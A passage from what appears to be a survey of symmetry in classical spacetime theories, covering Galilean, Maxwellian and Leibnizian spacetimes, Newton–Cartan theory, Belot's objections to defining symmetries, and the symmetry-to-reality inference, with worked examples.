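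Barrett and colleagues conclude that no criterion based only on automorphisms can be fully satisfactory. Their objection doesn't undermine the comparison between the two complete spacetimes, because those spacetimes have different automorphism groups, and a specific boost shows which piece of structure can't be defined in Galilean spacetime.

### The Weyl–Stein argument

The case for Galilean spacetime is often known as the Weyl–Stein argument, after the mathematician Hermann Weyl and the philosopher Howard Stein. Weatherall and Feintzeig (2026), in *The Geometry of the "Gauge Argument"*, give a modern version of it:

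1. Newton assumed all five pieces of Newtonian spacetime when he stated his laws.
2. The laws still hold after any transformation that preserves tₐ, hᵃᵇ and ∇, even if it changes ξᵃ.
3. The laws therefore require at most the structure that these transformations preserve, which is Galilean spacetime.
4. Galilean spacetime has less structure than Newtonian spacetime, because its group of automorphisms is strictly larger.

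This applies Earman's SP1 to absolute rest. It sets only an upper limit on the structure the laws require, so Weatherall and Feintzeig also consider removing ∇. The allowed transformations then include the change to Q's point of view. If we apply that change to P's history but keep the old ∇, P accelerates at −4 m/s² with no force on it, which violates the second law. The law would hold again only if we also transformed ∇, so it depends on ∇. Weatherall and Feintzeig consider it controversial whether some structure weaker than Galilean spacetime, but stronger than the two metrics alone, would be enough.

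### Why it took until the twentieth century

According to Weatherall and Feintzeig, who cite a 1967 paper by Stein, neither Newton nor Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz seems to have understood that acceleration could be absolute without velocity being absolute too. Newton accepted both as absolute. Leibniz, his main philosophical opponent, held in some of his writings that motion is only change in the relations between bodies, which would exclude both. But Stein's *Some Philosophical Prehistory of General Relativity* points out that Leibniz's physics conflicted with this view, because he also held that a free body moving continually in a circle would be a miracle, which presupposes a real difference between straight and circular motion.

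The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens came closest to separating the two notions. In notes from about 1688, he dismissed absolute velocity as a "chimera" but accepted differences in velocity as real, even between bodies that stay the same distance apart. For example, if Newton's two globes turn at 3 radians per second on a cord 1 m long, each moves at 1.5 m/s relative to their centre, in opposite directions, so their velocities differ by 3 m/s although the distance between them never changes. A boost of 10 m/s along their line of motion at a given moment changes their velocities at that moment to 11.5 and 8.5 m/s, which still differ by 3 m/s. Stein considers Huygens's view exactly the right conclusion about Newtonian mechanics, though Huygens lacked the mathematics to state it clearly. The notes remained unpublished for two centuries.

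The physicist Ludwig Lange removed the need for absolute space in 1885 without using spacetime geometry. He asked what it means for a free body to move in a straight line if nobody can observe absolute space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Space and Time* explains that for any one body, or even any two, we can choose coordinates in which they move in straight lines, however they actually move. Lange therefore used three free bodies, thrown from a single point in directions that don't all lie in one plane. He defined an inertial system as a set of coordinates in which all three move in straight lines and the distances they cover stay in proportion. We can then test the law of inertia by checking whether a fourth free body also moves uniformly in a straight line in these coordinates. If one inertial system exists, so does another for every constant velocity relative to it, and Lange's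 definition gives no reason to single out any of them as at rest.

Weatherall credits Weyl with the first discussion of what is now called Galilean spacetime, in 1918. Weyl and others were then using the four-dimensional geometry of relativity to reformulate older physics. Stein's 1967 paper brought the idea into the debate over what Newton's laws presuppose, and Earman's 1989 book compared it systematically with other classical spacetimes. The older literature can be confusing because Stein called the structure without absolute rest "Newtonian space-time", as DiSalle (2020) notes in *Absolute space and Newton's theory of relativity*.

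## Could still more spacetime structure be removed?

Galilean spacetime contains durations, distances at each moment and ∇, which distinguishes straight worldlines from curved ones. Weatherall and Feintzeig argued that Newton's second law fails without ∇, but they left open whether the law needs all of ∇ or only part of it. Earman's 1989 book describes two spacetimes with less structure. Maxwellian spacetime keeps an absolute difference between rotating and not rotating, which Leibnizian spacetime lacks.

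The table lists the transformations of position that preserve each spacetime. R is a rotation, u is a velocity, and a is a shift in position. R(t) and a(t) can vary with time in any smooth way. Shifts in time also preserve all four spacetimes.

| Spacetime | Transformations | Absolute velocity | Absolute linear acceleration | Absolute rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newtonian | x′ = Rx + a | yes | yes | yes |
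| Galilean | x′ = Rx + ut + a | no | yes | yes |
| Maxwellian | x′ = Rx + a(t) | no | no | yes |
| Leibnizian | x′ = R(t)x + a(t) | no | no | no |

If spacetime is pictured as a stack of cards, then in Maxwellian spacetime the cards can slide over one another but not turn, and in Leibnizian spacetime they can do both.

### Leibnizian spacetime and determinism

Newton's laws violate SP2 in Leibnizian spacetime, because some of its symmetries turn lawful histories into unlawful ones. Suppose a body with no force on it rests at x = 3 m. Let a(t) be zero until time 0 and t³ metres afterwards. This map preserves all durations and all distances at a moment, but in the new history the body accelerates at 6t m/s² after time 0, still with no force on it. Time-dependent rotations cause the same problem. If Newton's two globes are at rest with a slack cord, a map that gradually sets everything turning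 at 3 radians per second produces revolving globes whose cord is still slack, although Newton's laws require a tension of 9 newtons.

If we insisted on SP2 and looked for different laws, those laws would also have to allow the shifted history. The two histories agree until time 0, but two seconds later the body is at 3 m in one and 11 m in the other. Determinism would therefore fail, as it did with the earlier map that does nothing before noon.

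This argument assumes that the two histories are different. The map moves all bodies together, so someone who thinks only the distances between them are real can say that the two descriptions are of one history, and that nothing real is undetermined. Physicists say much the same about electromagnetism. Earman, in *Evaluating the Symmetry to Reality Inference*, explains that the electromagnetic potentials can change arbitrarily after time 0 while the electric and magnetic fields stay the same. Determinism therefore survives if only the fields are real.

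This reply is not enough for Newton's laws, however. Suppose two free bodies are 1 m apart at time 0 and the distance between them is not changing at that instant. If they are at rest relative to each other, they will still be 1 m apart a second later. If they are instead moving past each other at 3 m/s, at right angles to the line between them, they will be √10 m (about 3.2 m) apart. The two cases differ at time 0 only in whether the line between the bodies is turning, and there is no fact about that in Leibnizian spacetime. So even after we identify all the shifted and turned histories with one another, the distances and their rates of change do not determine what happens next.

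### Changing the laws to suit the group

With other laws, a larger group can work. The simplest example is on a line, where nothing can rotate and the Leibnizian transformations of position (leaving out reflections) are just the shifts a(t). Physicists often derive the laws of motion from a Lagrangian, a function that for Newton's laws is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. A time-dependent shift changes every velocity and so changes the kinetic energy. It doesn't change differences in velocity, so we can use a Lagrangian built from those:

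L = (1/2M) Σ mᵢmⱼ(vᵢ − vⱼ)² − V,

where the sum runs over pairs of bodies, M is the total mass and V depends only on distances. The first term is the ordinary kinetic energy minus that of the centre of mass.

For the two bodies on the spring, with masses of 2 and 3 kg, this becomes

L = 0.6(v_B − v_A)² − 30(x_B − x_A − 1)².

At time 0 the first term is 2.4 joules in both the original history and the boosted one, although their ordinary kinetic energies are 6 and 316 joules. Varying the position of either body gives the same equation of motion:

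1.2 × (acceleration of B relative to A) = −60 × (stretch of the spring).

With a stretch of 0.2 m, the relative acceleration is −10 m/s². Newton's laws give the same answer, since B accelerates at −4 m/s² and A at 6 m/s². But the law is now one equation for two positions, so it determines how the distance changes but not how the pair moves as a whole. SP2 holds, and the theory is deterministic about everything that is real according to the theory.

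In three dimensions, the same Lagrangian still allows arbitrary shifts a(t), but not arbitrary turning, because turning changes the direction of relative velocities. In 1982, the physicists Julian Barbour and Bruno Bertotti published a theory that removes the dependence on turning too. It shifts and turns one arrangement of all the bodies until it fits the next as closely as possible, with heavier bodies counting for more, and treats only the remaining mismatch as motion. If the two globes are the whole universe and revolve at a fixed distance, each arrangement fits the last one perfectly, so according to the theory nothing has moved.

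The price is a restriction on which histories are possible. According to Wallace (2016), in *Fundamental and emergent geometry in Newtonian physics*, Newton's laws do give us equations for the distances alone, but those equations contain the total angular momentum J. For the globes, the equation is

μ × (acceleration of the distance) = −T + J²/(μd³),

where T is the tension in the cord, d the distance and μ = 1 kg a combination of the two masses. When the globes turn at 3 radians per second, J is 3 kg m²/s and the last term is 9 newtons, which exactly balances the tension. Nothing about the present distances or their rates of change tells us the value of J. Barbour and Bertotti's theory fixes it at zero for the universe as a whole. Saunders adds that the total energy has to be zero too.

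Buckets and globes can still rotate in such a universe, provided the rest of the matter has the opposite angular momentum. A part of the universe counts as not rotating if it doesn't turn relative to the frames in which the total angular momentum is zero. The distribution of matter therefore determines which motions are rotations, which Wallace thinks is more or less what Mach had in mind. Newton's laws allow any total angular momentum, so evidence that the universe as a whole rotates would count against Barbour and Bertotti's theory but not against Newton's.

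### Corollary VI and Maxwellian spacetime

Maxwellian spacetime is a harder case, because Newton's laws seem to support dropping some structure. Corollary VI to the laws concerns bodies moving in any way relative to one another. If forces give all of them the same extra acceleration in the same direction, their relative motion is the same as it would have been without it. Suppose both bodies on the spring get an extra acceleration of 5 m/s² to the right. A now accelerates at 11 m/s² and B at 1 m/s², and the difference is still −10. This takes 10 newtons on A and 15 on B, since B is heavier, and gravity provides forces in just this proportion.

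Newton needed the result for the moons of Jupiter. Jupiter and its moons are close enough together that the Sun accelerates them all almost equally, so he could study how the moons move around Jupiter as if the Sun were not there.

Saunders argues that Corollary VI should lead us to drop absolute acceleration, just as Corollary V led people to drop absolute velocity. All that remains of ∇ is a way to compare directions in space at different times, and this is the structure of Maxwellian spacetime (Saunders prefers "Newton–Huygens spacetime"). In place of Newton's law for each body, he has a law for each pair:

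acceleration of j relative to k = (force on j)/mⱼ − (force on k)/mₖ.

For the revolving globes, the right-hand side has a size of 9/2 + 9/2 = 9 m/s². The arrow from one globe to the other is 1 m long and turns at 3 radians per second, so it changes at 3 m/s, and that change itself changes at 9 m/s². The equation therefore holds, and we didn't need the acceleration of either globe on its own to check it.

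Saunders argues that we can define relative acceleration directly, so it need not be defined as the difference between two absolute accelerations. The relative velocity of two bodies is the rate at which the arrow from one to the other changes, and their relative acceleration is the rate at which that relative velocity changes. Both definitions require us to compare directions at different times, but not places.

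For any solution of the pair equations, we can choose a(t) so that the centre of mass doesn't accelerate, and then Newton's original equations hold as well. The two theories therefore allow the same relative motions. The pair equations don't determine how the centre of mass moves, so Saunders regards its acceleration as surplus structure.

Saunders also argues that nobody has ever used absolute acceleration in practice. Suppose matter of density ρ fills an enormous sphere, and the solar system is at a distance R from its centre. The pull of the matter further out than R cancels, and the rest acts as if it were all at the centre, so the acceleration is

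a = G × (4/3)πR³ρ / R² = (4/3)πGρR,

where G is the gravitational constant. The acceleration grows with R. By Saunders's estimate, it would exceed the Earth's acceleration towards the Sun in a universe about 10³⁸ m across. That is far larger than the part we can see, but we have no evidence that the universe is smaller. If it is infinite and uniform, we can draw the sphere around any point we like and get any acceleration we like.

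As far as anyone knows, the solar system could be accelerating enormously. Newton's predictions about the planets succeed regardless, because distant matter accelerates all the bodies in the solar system almost equally, and by Corollary VI this makes no difference to their relative motions. In a draft of Book 3, Newton proposed to neglect such a force as "imaginary and precarious".

### Why linear acceleration goes and rotation stays

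Wallace concludes more generally that there is something unstable about Galilean spacetime as the setting for a theory of the whole universe. We can describe the universe by the relations among its bodies, α, and the position of the whole, r. In Newtonian mechanics, the positions and velocities at a moment determine the accelerations, so the acceleration of α is some function of α, r and their rates of change. Because shifting everything is a symmetry, this function can't depend on r, and because boosting everything is also a symmetry, it can't depend on the rate of change of r. The acceleration of α therefore depends only on α and its rate of change. We can delete the law for r without losing anything that an observer inside the universe could detect, and the remaining theory is symmetric under every time-dependent shift a(t).

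Symmetry under shifts and boosts is enough to eliminate r only if accelerations depend on nothing more than positions and velocities. Both kinds of symmetry are necessary, so the same argument fails for rotation. Turning the universe through a fixed angle preserves Newton's laws, but setting it spinning at a fixed rate does not, as the tension in the globes' cord shows. This is why J appears in the equations for distances.

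Wallace's argument, like the argument against absolute rest, is one of economy. It gives a reason to drop absolute acceleration from a theory of the whole universe, but it doesn't prove that absolute acceleration doesn't exist.

### Newton–Cartan theory

The philosopher Eleanor Knox also started from Corollary VI but ended up with what looks like a different spacetime. Élie Cartan and Kurt Friedrichs developed it in the 1920s, by analogy with general relativity. In Newton–Cartan theory, gravity is not a force. A curved derivative operator, ∇̃, replaces the flat ∇ of Galilean spacetime, and a body in free fall follows a worldline that is straight by the standard of ∇̃:

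- Newtonian gravity in Galilean spacetime: vⁿ∇ₙvᵃ = −∇ᵃφ
- Newton–Cartan theory: vⁿ∇̃ₙvᵃ = 0

Here v is the body's 4-velocity and φ is the gravitational potential. A falling stone accelerates according to the first equation but not the second. In Newton–Cartan theory, someone standing on the ground accelerates upwards because the ground pushes them off the straight path.

*Maxwell gravitation* (Dewar, 2017) describes the redundancy that this removes. We can say either that a distant stone is unaccelerated and has no gravitational field around it, or that a uniform field accelerates the stone and everything else at 5 m/s². All relative motions are the same either way. Both descriptions correspond to a single model of Newton–Cartan theory, in which the stone is in free fall and there is no further fact about whether a uniform field accelerates it.

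But ∇̃ still provides an absolute standard of acceleration, and Maxwellian spacetime has none. *Maxwell-Huygens, Newton-Cartan, and Saunders-Knox Spacetimes* (Weatherall 2015) explains how Saunders and Knox can both be right. One Newton–Cartan model corresponds to many Galilean descriptions, and Weatherall proved that their flat derivative operators share exactly a standard of rotation, which gives Maxwellian spacetime. Conversely, if we start with Maxwellian spacetime and add all the paths that freely falling bodies could take, exactly one ∇̃ makes all those paths straight.

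Weatherall therefore thinks Saunders was wrong to deny that any standard of acceleration is privileged. We can build an instrument that detects such a standard by suspending a weight on springs in the middle of a box. The weight stays in the middle if the box is in free fall and moves off-centre if the box is standing on the ground.

Dewar thinks this misses Saunders's point. For Weatherall, the evidence includes the paths that bodies would take, while for Saunders it includes only the motions that actually occur. Saunders's example is a universe with a single particle that has no parts. Newton–Cartan theory allows infinitely many such universes, with differently curved spacetimes. Saunders sees only one, in which there is nothing to say about how the particle moves. Whether the differences in curvature are real depends on whether what other particles would do, if there were any, counts as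 a fact about the one-particle universe.

### How much matter does it take?

Dewar gave field equations for gravity in Maxwellian spacetime, for matter spread continuously through space. They determine how neighbouring bits of matter accelerate relative to each other. When gravity is the only force, a neighbour at a small distance d accelerates towards a given bit of matter at an average of (4/3)πGρd over three perpendicular directions, where ρ is the density of matter. Dewar proved that each solution matches exactly one Newton–Cartan model if the density is nowhere zero, because the matter then supplies the standard of acceleration that Maxwellian spacetime lacks. He thought that empty regions would break the match, since they contain no matter whose motion would show how spacetime is curved.

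Chen (2023), in *Newtonian Gravitation in Maxwell Spacetime*, showed that the match holds unless the universe is completely empty. If two Newton–Cartan models have the same matter and the same standard of rotation, their standards of acceleration differ by the gradient of a function that obeys Laplace's equation. If such a gradient is zero throughout one region of space, it is zero everywhere at that moment. Two models that agree where there is matter therefore agree everywhere.

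Chen admits that this uniqueness depends on choosing, as Newton–Cartan theory does, to count matter as unaccelerated when only gravity acts on it. We could instead say that some universal force accelerates everything equally, though by Corollary VI such a force would make no difference to how bodies move relative to one another. Chen replies that adding the force does not change the curvature of spacetime, so it is an extra assumption and not part of gravity.

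There was also a worry that Dewar had used structure he meant to discard. He defined a standard of rotation as a class of derivative operators that agree about rotation, but each operator also has a standard of acceleration. *A Brief Comment on Maxwell(/Newton)[-Huygens] Spacetime* (2017) defines rotation without derivative operators, and Chen rewrote the field equations using only that definition. In *On Coordinate-Based and Coordinate-Free Approaches to Maxwellian Spacetime*, March (2025) then connected the field equations with Saunders's theory of particles. The field equations follow from Saunders's pair equations when the particles blend into a continuous fluid. For separate particles, the pair equations follow from the field equations if relative accelerations fall off quickly enough at great distances.

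Dewar rejects using the same method to reach Leibnizian spacetime. The resulting theory would only list the paths of falling bodies that are lawful according to some choice of ∇ and some gravitational field. Dewar calls this a pseudo-theory because no equations that mention only Leibnizian structure would pick out the same paths. Chen agrees that we should stop at Maxwellian spacetime. To go further, we have to accept either a restriction like Barbour and Bertotti's or a theory without equations of its own.

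### The whole universe or a part of it

The arguments so far against absolute acceleration concern a whole universe, or an isolated system seen from inside. Giving everything the same extra acceleration of 5 m/s² changes no relative motion, but giving it only to Jupiter and its moons would change their orbit around the Sun. Wallace shows that when we study an isolated system from outside, its symmetries are again only the Galilean ones, and the surrounding matter determines which frames count as unaccelerated. Galilean spacetime is still the right setting in that case.

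The same difference appears in the conditions physicists impose far from matter. A time-dependent shift adds to the gravitational potential a term that grows with distance. If we require the potential to vanish at infinity, as textbooks usually do, we exclude every such shift except the boosts and constant shifts, and the symmetry group shrinks to the Galilean group. This requirement makes sense for a system like the Earth and Moon, which we can idealise as far from everything else. Knox objects that, when applied to the whole universe, the requirement separates gravity from inertia in a way that nobody could check without surveying all matter.

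We can't drop the requirement without replacing it, though. Wallace points out that the distribution of matter does not by itself determine the gravitational field, so a theory with no condition at infinity is badly indeterministic. A weaker condition can restore determinism and still allow the time-dependent shifts. The choice between the Galilean and Maxwellian groups therefore depends on the exact laws, including their boundary conditions, and on whether we apply them to the whole universe or to part of it.

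## Which maps between solutions count as symmetries of a theory?

Boosts and time-dependent shifts are maps of spacetime that move every body by the same rule. Physics also has symmetries that move nothing, such as changes to the electromagnetic potentials that leave the electric and magnetic fields alone. To reason about those in the same way, we need a definition of symmetry that doesn't mention spacetime. The obvious definition, any map that takes solutions of a theory's equations to solutions, is far too broad.

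### Belot's problem

Belot examines two doctrines that much of the philosophical literature seems to assume:

- **D1:** The symmetries of a theory are the maps that take solutions to solutions.
- **D2:** Two solutions are related by a symmetry if and only if they are physically equivalent, meaning that each is as good as the other for representing any given situation.

The bodies on the spring stay at rest 1 m apart in one lawful history and oscillate violently in another. A map that swaps these two histories and leaves every other history unchanged takes solutions to solutions, so D1 counts it as a symmetry and D2 makes the two histories equivalent. The same argument applies to any other pair, so D1 and D2 make all the theory's solutions equivalent. A utility function that respected all these symmetries would have to give every solution the same value.

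Requiring the map to be smooth doesn't help much. Suppose three bodies with different masses attract one another by gravity. Each has three position coordinates and three velocity coordinates, so 18 numbers fix a solution. Belot expects that for any two points in the 18-dimensional space of solutions, some smooth map of the space takes one to the other. Yet we ordinarily think this theory has few symmetries, namely those of spacetime.

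In *Why gauge?*, Gomes (2021) also considers D1 far too weak and requires that the definition of a symmetry not single out particular histories. This excludes the swap, which has to specify the two histories it exchanges. Gomes expects the requirement to deal with some of Belot's other counterexamples, but probably not all.

### Classical and generalised symmetries

Mathematicians have several stricter definitions. A classical symmetry, or point symmetry, has to come from a smooth change of the theory's variables. For a body on a line, these are the time t and the position q. The change sends each point (t, q) to a new point, and so moves a history by moving every point on its graph. A map that swaps two histories and leaves the others alone doesn't work like this, because other histories cross those two, and moving the points where they cross would generally move the other histories as well.

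In typical theories of several Newtonian particles, the classical symmetries are just the spacetime symmetries, and D2 gives sensible results. It fails for the harmonic oscillator, a body that a force pulls back towards a fixed centre in proportion to its distance. In suitable units its acceleration is −q, and every solution has the form

q = A cos t + B sin t.

Adding 2 cos t to the position at every time changes the acceleration by −2 cos t, which is what the law requires for the extra displacement, so the new history is also lawful, with A + 2 in place of A. If the body was at rest at the centre (A = B = 0), it now swings between 2 m and −2 m and reaches a speed of 2 m/s. A similar map changes B. Classical symmetries therefore connect every solution to every other, and D2 implies that resting at the centre is equivalent to swinging around it.

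The wave equation has the same problem, because the sum of two of its solutions is also a solution. To turn a solution u₁ into another solution u₂, we add u₂ − u₁, which is also a solution. If this counts as a symmetry, a still rope is equivalent to one with waves travelling along it. The same goes for the heat equation and for Maxwell's equations without charges.

D2 can still seem hard to deny for classical symmetries. Belot asks how we could reasonably treat two solutions differently when the map between them only rewrites the theory's variables and leaves the form of the equations unchanged. For the oscillator, we can do so because q already means the distance from the centre, which the map changes from 0 to 2 m at time 0.

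The comparison with boosts is awkward, however. A boost of 10 m/s adds 10t to a body's position, just as the oscillator map adds 2 cos t. The solutions for a single free body are x = a + ut, so boosts and shifts connect all of them too. Belot accepts this consequence, since nothing distinguishes the solutions once we disregard differences of place and velocity. Gryb (2025) does not accept it in *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time*. A free particle is a good model of an object drifting through an orbiting spacecraft, and it would be absurd to say it has no empirical content. The maps for the free body and the oscillator are formally alike, so any reason for treating them differently has to come from what x and q represent.

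Emmy Noether introduced a wider class, the generalised symmetries, in which the change may also depend on velocities and other derivatives. This class includes every classical symmetry, so the counterexamples remain, and it also adds new ones. The Korteweg–de Vries equation for waves in shallow water has only a few classical symmetries, which shift, boost or rescale a wave. But its generalised symmetries form an infinite-dimensional family, and Belot thinks many of these symmetries must relate physically different waves.

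### Variational and Hamiltonian symmetries

Another approach is to require that a symmetry preserve the Lagrangian from which the equations of motion follow. These variational symmetries interest physicists because, as Noether proved, each continuous family of them corresponds to a conserved quantity. *On Symmetry and Conserved Quantities in Classical Mechanics* notes that, with one caveat, every variational symmetry is a symmetry of the equations of motion, but not every symmetry of the equations of motion is variational. For instance, adding an arbitrary wave to a solution of the wave equation gives another solution, but it is not a variational symmetry.

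Unfortunately, boosts aren't either. A boost by u changes a free body's Lagrangian from ½mv² to ½m(v + u)². The usual remedy is to let the Lagrangian change by a total derivative, meaning the rate of change of some function of position and time, since this doesn't affect the equations of motion. The boost then qualifies, because it adds

muv + ½mu² = d/dt (mux + ½mu²t).

But so does the troublesome oscillator map. For a mass of 1 kg the oscillator's Lagrangian is ½(v² − q²), and adding 2 cos t to q changes it by

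−d/dt (2q sin t + sin 2t).

Belot thinks the oscillator is a counterexample even without the remedy, though this particular map counts as a symmetry only with it. The remedy also makes adding an arbitrary wave a symmetry again.

Hamiltonian symmetries act on states, which consist of the positions and momenta at one moment. They must preserve the energy and the symplectic form, a geometric structure on the space of states that, together with the energy, determines how each state evolves. They therefore can't map a 1 kg oscillator resting at the centre, which has no energy, to one that swings out to 2 m, which has 2 joules. But this definition also excludes boosts, which generally change the kinetic energy. Belot considers it too strict, because we normally regard solutions related by a spacetime symmetry as equivalent.

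The definition is also still too broad. Suppose an oscillator moves in a plane with x = cos t and y = cos t, so it goes back and forth along a diagonal line. Delaying the y motion by a quarter of a cycle changes y to sin t, and the body then moves in a circle. The energy is 1 joule either way. Because the x and y motions are independent, the delay also preserves the symplectic form, so the map is a Hamiltonian symmetry. It doesn't single out a particular history, so Gomes's requirement doesn't exclude it.

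Belot's astronomical example is the Kepler problem, in which a planet orbits a fixed sun. Energy and angular momentum are conserved, and so is the Lenz–Runge vector,

(1/μ) p × (q × p) − q/|q|,

where q is the planet's position, p its momentum and μ a constant that depends on the masses. The vector points towards the place where the planet comes closest to the sun, and its length is the eccentricity of the orbit. The corresponding Hamiltonian symmetries change an orbit's eccentricity and orientation but not the length of its long axis. They therefore relate a circular orbit with a radius of 150 million km to an ellipse on which the distance from the sun varies between 30 and 270 million km. On the ellipse, sunlight is 81 times as strong at the nearest point as at the farthest, so nobody would call the two orbits equivalent.

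Belot allows that a weaker principle may be true, perhaps that solutions are equivalent whenever the map between them is both a Hamiltonian and a classical symmetry. The quarter-cycle delay would fail this test, because the delayed value of y depends on the velocity as well as the position. But boosts would fail it too, so the principle could at best identify some of the equivalent solutions. Belot challenges others to find a formal definition that makes D2 true, but is not optimistic.

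One could instead keep something like D1 and give up D2. *The Meaning and Facets of `Symmetry' in Physics* defines a symmetry of a law as a group of transformations that take solutions to solutions, and holds that symmetries in the ordinary sense do change the physical state, unlike gauge symmetries, which relate two descriptions of the same state. Suppose two bodies have the same mass and we exchange their positions throughout a history. The result is a different history if one body is red and the other blue, but the same history with the labels exchanged if nothing distinguishes them even in principle. The equations of motion contain only the masses, so they are the same in both cases and don't determine which case we are in.

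### Adding what observers can detect

Several philosophers have tried to supply the missing information by appealing to observation. Ismael and van Fraassen (2003), in *Symmetry as a guide to superfluous theoretical structure*, keep D1, as Belot reads them, but count two solutions as equivalent only if they also roughly agree in the features we can directly perceive. This criterion gives the verdicts Belot was looking for. An oscillator at rest looks different from one swinging through 4 m, so those solutions are not equivalent. Boosting everything leaves all distances between bodies unchanged, so boosted histories are equivalent.

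But the symmetry condition plays no part in reaching them. By the swap argument, any two solutions are related by some map, so the condition is always satisfied. This leaves only the rule that lawful histories are equivalent if they look the same. Taken literally, this rule counts too many histories as equivalent, since an oscillator that swings through a billionth of a metre looks just like one at rest. We could count instrument readings as perceivable features, but we would then need to know what instruments can measure, and whether they can measure absolute velocity is part of what we wanted to find out.

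The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta builds undetectability into the definition of symmetry by requiring a symmetry to preserve how things appear to observers as well as the laws. According to Belot, Dasgupta argued in a 2010 draft that the definition must involve something like the notion of a mental state. This definition again excludes the oscillator map and includes boosts. However, it makes symmetries undetectable by definition, so we have to show that boosts are undetectable before we can call them symmetries. Belot mentions an account by Richard Healey that goes further and makes physical equivalence part of the definition, so on that account we can't use symmetry to establish equivalence.

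Dasgupta's definition isn't circular in the same way, because the laws can help us find out what is detectable. If we assume only that people can observe the distances between bodies, Newton's laws imply that absolute velocity never affects anything observable. They would not imply this if they included a drag on motion through absolute space. The argument needs a starting list of observable things, but we don't have to decide in advance whether absolute velocity belongs on it.

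In *Redundant Epistemic Symmetries*, Read and Møller-Nielsen criticize the proposals of Ismael and van Fraassen, of Dasgupta, and of Adam Caulton, and develop their own. They then worry that on all such accounts, including their own, symmetries become redundant as a tool for working out what reality is like according to a theory. In the case of the spring, for example, once we know that two lawful histories agree in everything observable, it is hard to see what a map between them could add, though it is a further question whether they are one history or two.

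### Counting what the laws need

Gryb's solution gives the laws more to do. It builds on a proposal by the physicist Paul Dirac, who looked for redundancy where a theory's equations fail to determine how some quantity evolves. Gryb asks for a list of quantities that meets four conditions:

1. The values of the listed quantities at one time determine their values at later times.
2. No quantity outside the list affects them.
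3. The list is sufficient to represent the phenomena under study.
4. The list contains nothing that is unnecessary for this.

For Gryb, then, a gauge symmetry is a transformation that changes something in the theory's description but nothing on the list. Ismael's *Symmetry and Superfluous Structure* similarly defines superfluous structure as structure that plays no role in supporting dynamical behaviour.

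For the two bodies on the spring, the full description at a moment consists of four numbers, the two positions and the two velocities. But the distance between the bodies obeys its own equation, so its value and rate of change at one time determine it at all later times. These two numbers are enough if we only want to represent how the bodies move relative to each other. For that purpose, the full description fails the fourth condition, and boosts count as redundant.

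Predicting the oscillator's motion requires both its position and its velocity. A body at the centre might be resting there or passing through at 2 m/s, and its future depends on which. Adding 2 cos t changes the position at time 0, which is on the list, so it is not a gauge symmetry. The same reasoning excludes the map from the line to the circle, since it changes the position or velocity in the y direction.

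The test also gives better results than appealing only to what we can perceive. Gryb borrows an example from Henri Poincaré, who imagined people on an Earth where thick clouds always hide the stars. They can't tell which way the Earth is facing and can leave this out of their physics. But their physics must include its angular momentum, because what happens on the ground depends on it. For the same reason, a list for Newton's globes has to include their angular momentum, even for observers who can directly perceive only distances.

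On this account, the same equation can have different gauge symmetries in different uses. To describe how a ship moves along a coast, we need its velocity relative to the shore, so boosting the ship is not a gauge symmetry. Similarly, if we make a planet's orbit 4 times as large and its period 8 times as long, it still obeys Newton's law of gravitation. Astronomers can tell the two orbits apart by comparing them with other planets and clocks, so this rescaling is not a gauge symmetry either. But Gryb argues that a rescaling of this general kind is a gauge symmetry for the universe as a whole, which has no rulers or clocks outside it.

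How much we have to assume about equivalence in advance depends on the theory. *Nomic Structure and Reduction* (Gryb and Thébault 2026) distinguishes theories whose equations determine a unique future from theories whose equations don't. The Lagrangian built from differences in velocity is an example of the second kind, since it gave only one equation for the positions of two bodies on a line. Such a theory makes definite predictions only if we treat some solutions as equivalent, and we can discover this from the equations without first deciding what is observable.

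Newton's equations determine a unique future for each set of initial positions and velocities. Gryb and Thébault think there are good physical reasons to identify histories that differ only by a constant shift in position, but no inconsistency in treating them as distinct. The same is true of boosted histories. The four-number and two-number lists for the spring both have a well-defined evolution, and we can prefer the shorter one only if we never need absolute velocity to represent anything we observe. Gryb's test therefore needs this premise about observation, though it doesn't assume that boosted histories are equivalent.

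## Does a symmetry of the laws show that nothing real differs?

Gryb's test counts absolute velocity as redundant only with the help of a premise about what we can observe. The most common argument against absolute velocity needs such a premise too:

1. A boost of everything in the universe preserves the laws of motion.
2. So no measurement can reveal a body's absolute velocity.
3. Other things being equal, we should not believe in quantities that no measurement can reveal.
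4. So, other things being equal, we should not believe in absolute velocity.

Earman calls this reasoning the symmetry-to-reality inference. In its strongest form, any two histories related by a symmetry of the laws are the same history, and only invariants correspond to anything real. Few philosophers accept a claim this strong. Dasgupta, for example, holds only that we have some reason to think a quantity isn't real if it varies under the symmetries of laws that we have reason to think are true and complete.

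### Leibniz's shifted worlds

An early version of the argument appears in the letters that Leibniz exchanged in 1715 and 1716 with Samuel Clarke, an English clergyman and philosopher who defended Newton. Leibniz supposed for the sake of argument that space was absolute, and imagined God placing all the bodies in the universe somewhere else in it, with the same distances between them. Since the parts of absolute space are all alike, God could have no reason to prefer one placement to the other. But Leibniz held that nothing happens without a sufficient reason, and that two things that differ in no discernible way are one thing. He concluded that the two universes are the same. He took a similar view of the whole universe moving through space, because he thought that a motion that nobody could observe is no motion at all.

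Clarke replied that a man shut in a ship's cabin can't tell whether the ship is sailing smoothly or at rest, yet the two states really differ. If the ship suddenly stopped, the man would feel the difference. Clarke thought the same was true of the universe. But the man feels a jolt because the ship stops before he does. If every body in the universe lost the same velocity at the same moment, then by Newton's Corollary VI the bodies would go on moving relative to one another as before, and nobody would feel anything.

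Leibniz's conclusion depends on principles about God and about reasons, and many people now reject these principles. The modern argument relies instead on a claim about measurement and a preference for theories that posit less.

### Why should a symmetry make velocity unmeasurable?

John Roberts, in *A Puzzle about Laws, Symmetries and Measurability*, argues that the step from premise 1 to premise 2 is surprisingly hard to explain. Roberts compares dynamical symmetries, which preserve the laws, with empirical symmetries, which preserve every measurable quantity. In Newton's mechanics they seem to be the same transformations. When we seem to measure the direction of a rocket's acceleration, we measure the angle between the acceleration and something else, such as a line from the centre of the Earth through the launch pad. Rotating the whole universe changes the direction but preserves the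 angle, so this case is not an exception.

Every empirical symmetry is dynamical because Newton's laws are regularities among measurable quantities such as masses, distances and accelerations, so a change that leaves all of these the same leaves the laws true. The converse, that every dynamical symmetry is empirical, is harder to show, because several measurable quantities might change together in a way that keeps the laws true. If we doubled every force and every acceleration, for instance, force would still equal mass times acceleration.

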